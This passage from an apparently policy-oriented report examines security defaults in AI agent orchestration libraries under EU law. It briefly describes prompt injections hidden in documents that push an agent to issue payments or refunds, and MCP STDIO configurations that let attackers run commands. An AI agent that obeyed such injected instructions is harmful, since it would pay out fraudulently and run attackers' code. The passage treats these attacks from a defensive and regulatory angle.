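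The AI Act, adopted in 2024, also makes exceptions for free tools. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, need written agreements with suppliers about the information and technical help the suppliers will give them. The Act exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, unless they supply a general-purpose model. An orchestration library contains no model, so it most likely qualifies as a tool. The retailer's support agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but the retailer would have to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

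A high-risk AI system that demonstrably meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rule. Secure defaults could therefore become a usual part of complying with both laws. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish guidance on how the laws fit together.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

The most relevant voluntary advice on defaults dates from 2023, before most agent libraries existed. CISA and partner agencies from several countries urged software manufacturers to ship products in a secure configuration. They also proposed replacing "hardening guides", which explain how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain how to relax its protection and the risks of doing so. The advice covers software in general and does not single out orchestration libraries.

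LangChain's guardrail documentation is a hardening guide in this sense, because it starts with an unprotected agent and explains how to add checks. CrewAI's SQL tool is now read-only by default, so its documentation is closer to a loosening guide.

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025, and the European standards body ETSI based a standard on it. Both are for organisations that build and run AI systems in general. A company could use them to question a software supplier, but neither lists the settings that LangChain or Semantic Kernel should have on.

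Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that follows a standard cited in the EU's official journal will be presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The EU had cited no such standard by July 27, 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Standards writers could still define "secure by default" for an agent library, for example by requiring that a failed check stop a tool call.

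### Five ways to influence defaults

Public debate about defaults in orchestration libraries is still thin, so some of these options have no clear sponsor.

| Option | Who supports it | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Required safe defaults | The EU, for commercial products | Extending the duty to free libraries |
| A published list of defaults | An inference from the EU's rules on instructions | Requiring it for free libraries |
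| Conditions for public purchases | The EU allows stricter conditions than its general rules | Conditions written for agents |
| Public funding | The EU allows public bodies to fund security checks of free software | Paying for maintenance as well |
| Duties on deployers alone | LangChain's policies make developers responsible for their applications | Making this the general legal rule |

Extending the first duty to free libraries would have the widest effect and meet the most resistance. Weng and colleagues recommend that framework maintainers adopt safer defaults, but they do not propose a law.

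Maintainers could publish a list of defaults with little effort. For each release, they could state whether the library screens input, checks tool arguments, runs code in a sandbox and asks for approval, and what it does when a check fails. The retailer could read the list in a few minutes. It would help careful buyers more than hurried developers, who might never open it, but researchers and journalists could also use it to compare libraries.

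Public buyers could act before any new law is passed. The Cyber Resilience Act lets any organisation set stricter requirements for software it buys for its own purposes. A city buying a benefits chatbot could ask the supplier to show that the approval step stops a test payment, even when the instruction to pay is hidden in a document. That condition would apply to the finished application, so the supplier couldn't meet it by citing a feature it hadn't turned on. Larger suppliers might then ask library maintainers for defaults that pass the test.

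The act lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestation programmes for free software. Developers, users or public bodies could pay to have a library assessed against some or all of the act's requirements. An attestation could show the retailer that a library met those requirements when it was assessed, but it would not fund fixes for later flaws. The end of LLM Guard suggests that maintenance may need money more than assessment does.

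*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly for making safety measures easier to adopt, which it describes as "another powerful lever" besides regulation. The paper came out of a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, organised by Mozilla and Columbia University. It says a lack of standardisation makes work harder for developers, because many safety tools duplicate one another or don't work together. Publicly funding shared interfaces, so that a detector written for NeMo Guardrails could also run in LangChain, would fit this argument.

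One advantage of leaving safety checks entirely to deployers is that a retailer, for example, knows its own refund rules. But the retailer can't easily find out that a check in somebody else's code treats errors as approval. A duty on deployers therefore works better if maintainers also have to disclose such behavior.

### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

In 2026 the security company OX Security and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about who was responsible for a risky design. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Developers use its official software development kits, available in several programming languages, much as they use an orchestration library.

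An application can connect to a tool through STDIO (standard input and output), where it starts the tool as a program on the same computer and exchanges text with it. The command that starts the program normally comes from a configuration file. If a developer lets users fill in part of that configuration, for example through a web form for adding tools, an attacker can enter a different command and the computer will run it.

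*Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, by OX Security, reports that OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and that its research led to more than ten CVEs rated high or critical. The affected projects include Langflow and LiteLLM, a library for calling models from different providers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers the behavior was "expected".

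Some accounts also report that Anthropic called the design a secure default and considered developers responsible for checking the input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* traces that description to OX. The only word Anthropic itself had put on the record was "expected".

Anthropic has a reasonable technical case. A feature for starting programs has to accept commands, and the development kit can't distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's. A developer who lets the public choose the command has made a serious mistake. LangChain takes a similar position on tools that developers connect to an agent.

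But the same mistake in so many projects suggests that the design makes it easy. The maintainers could reduce the danger without removing the feature. For example, the development kits could accept only programs that the developer had listed as approved, and require an explicitly named setting for anything else. Some developers would turn the protection off, but a reviewer could find where they had done so by searching for the setting. OX has not shown how many of the mistakes such a default would have prevented.

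OX's largest figures also call for caution. The 150 million figure is for downloads, not users, and "up to 200,000" servers is an upper estimate. OX also reports a count of more than 7,000 exposed servers. The successful tests on six platforms are better evidence that the problem is real. OX sells products that detect this pattern, so it benefits from the attention.

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This is broad enough to include a design that works as its maintainers planned, so calling a behavior intended would not necessarily exclude it. A manufacturer would have to address the danger in its risk assessment, while a steward would mainly have to handle the report under its security policy.

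### The case for acting, and the objections

A library is an efficient place for a rule because a few maintainers can change the behavior of many applications. When LangChain Core changed three unsafe defaults, developers who accepted small updates got the safer versions without doing anything else. The maintainers' incentives are another argument for regulation. If an agent pays a fraudulent refund, the retailer loses money and the maintainers don't, but the maintainers get the complaints if a new default breaks working programs.

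*EU CRA*, an analysis of a late draft of the act, gives an example from outside AI. Serious flaws in libwebp, a free image library maintained by Google, forced a rushed security update around the world. The analysis points out that the act doesn't apply to libwebp itself, despite the library's importance. Under the Commission's later draft guidance, Google might be libwebp's steward, but that status still wouldn't require secure defaults.

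It is uncertain how much a rule for orchestration libraries would achieve. Most agent projects in Wang and colleagues' sample did not use LangChain, and better framework defaults could fix only a minority of the gaps that Weng and colleagues found. These findings support a modest rule more than an ambitious one.

A legal duty could cover a library's technical defaults and leave business rules to the deployer. Whatever an application is for, a server should require a password, a model's code should not run outside a sandbox without the developer's consent, and a crashed check should not count as approval. A law requiring LangChain to block improper refunds would be pointless, because the library's developers don't know what each application is for. Prompt-injection detectors should also be left to the deployer for now, because the harm from a false alarm varies so much between applications.

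The burden on volunteers is a more serious problem. Taylor Wessing's *Cyber security and open source software in products with digital elements* warns that the risk of being liable for how others use their code may discourage open-source developers and slow innovation. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, objects that lawmakers wrote the Cyber Resilience Act with traditional manufacturing in mind. It adds that the act assumes a steward can impose policies on a project, although open-source development is often decentralised.

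The act already addresses part of this objection by exempting contributors and unpaid individuals and by not fining stewards. Several of the main orchestration libraries also belong to companies that can afford a security team, including Microsoft and LangChain. But an exemption helps only people who know it covers them. *Maintainer considering removing project due to CRA obligations and uncertainty*, an Eclipse Foundation mailing-list discussion from December 2024, takes its title from a maintainer's doubts about continuing. Dick Brooks, of the US company Business Cyber Guardian, wrote there that the definition of a steward made him think his company might be one.

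Any wider duty should therefore have a simple test for who is covered. For example, a rule could apply only to companies above a certain revenue that control a library's releases, whether or not they charge for the library. That would avoid most disputes over free libraries with paid services. But it would also give companies a reason to transfer a library to a foundation, so lawmakers would have to decide how long the company remained responsible afterwards.

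Developers can also avoid a required check by switching it off, as some PyTorch users did with safe loading, by staying on an old version, or by calling the model provider directly with their own loop. This limits what any rule for libraries can achieve and is a good reason to keep duties on deployers as well. It is a weaker argument against changing the default, because the change still protects developers who would never have made a decision about the check.

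False assurance is harder to avoid. If a law required every library to include an injection filter, maintainers could comply by adding a poor one, and the retailer might stop looking for better protection. Many of the open-source agents that Weng and colleagues examined had plenty of checks but incomplete protection, so an inspector who only counted checks would have learned little. A fixed list of required features would also go out of date quickly.

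A rule about results would be better than one requiring a filter. A standard could require that a tool call not go ahead when its check crashes, returns an unreadable answer or never runs. A test laboratory could make a check fail on purpose and see whether `issue_refund` still pays. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to test their products regularly. According to Orrick, mechanically repeating the same tests does not satisfy the guidance, and manufacturers have to review whether new threats call for different ones. That would be useful for agents, because prompt injections that worked in 2024 are a poor test of whether an agent can resist an attacker who has tried the current model.
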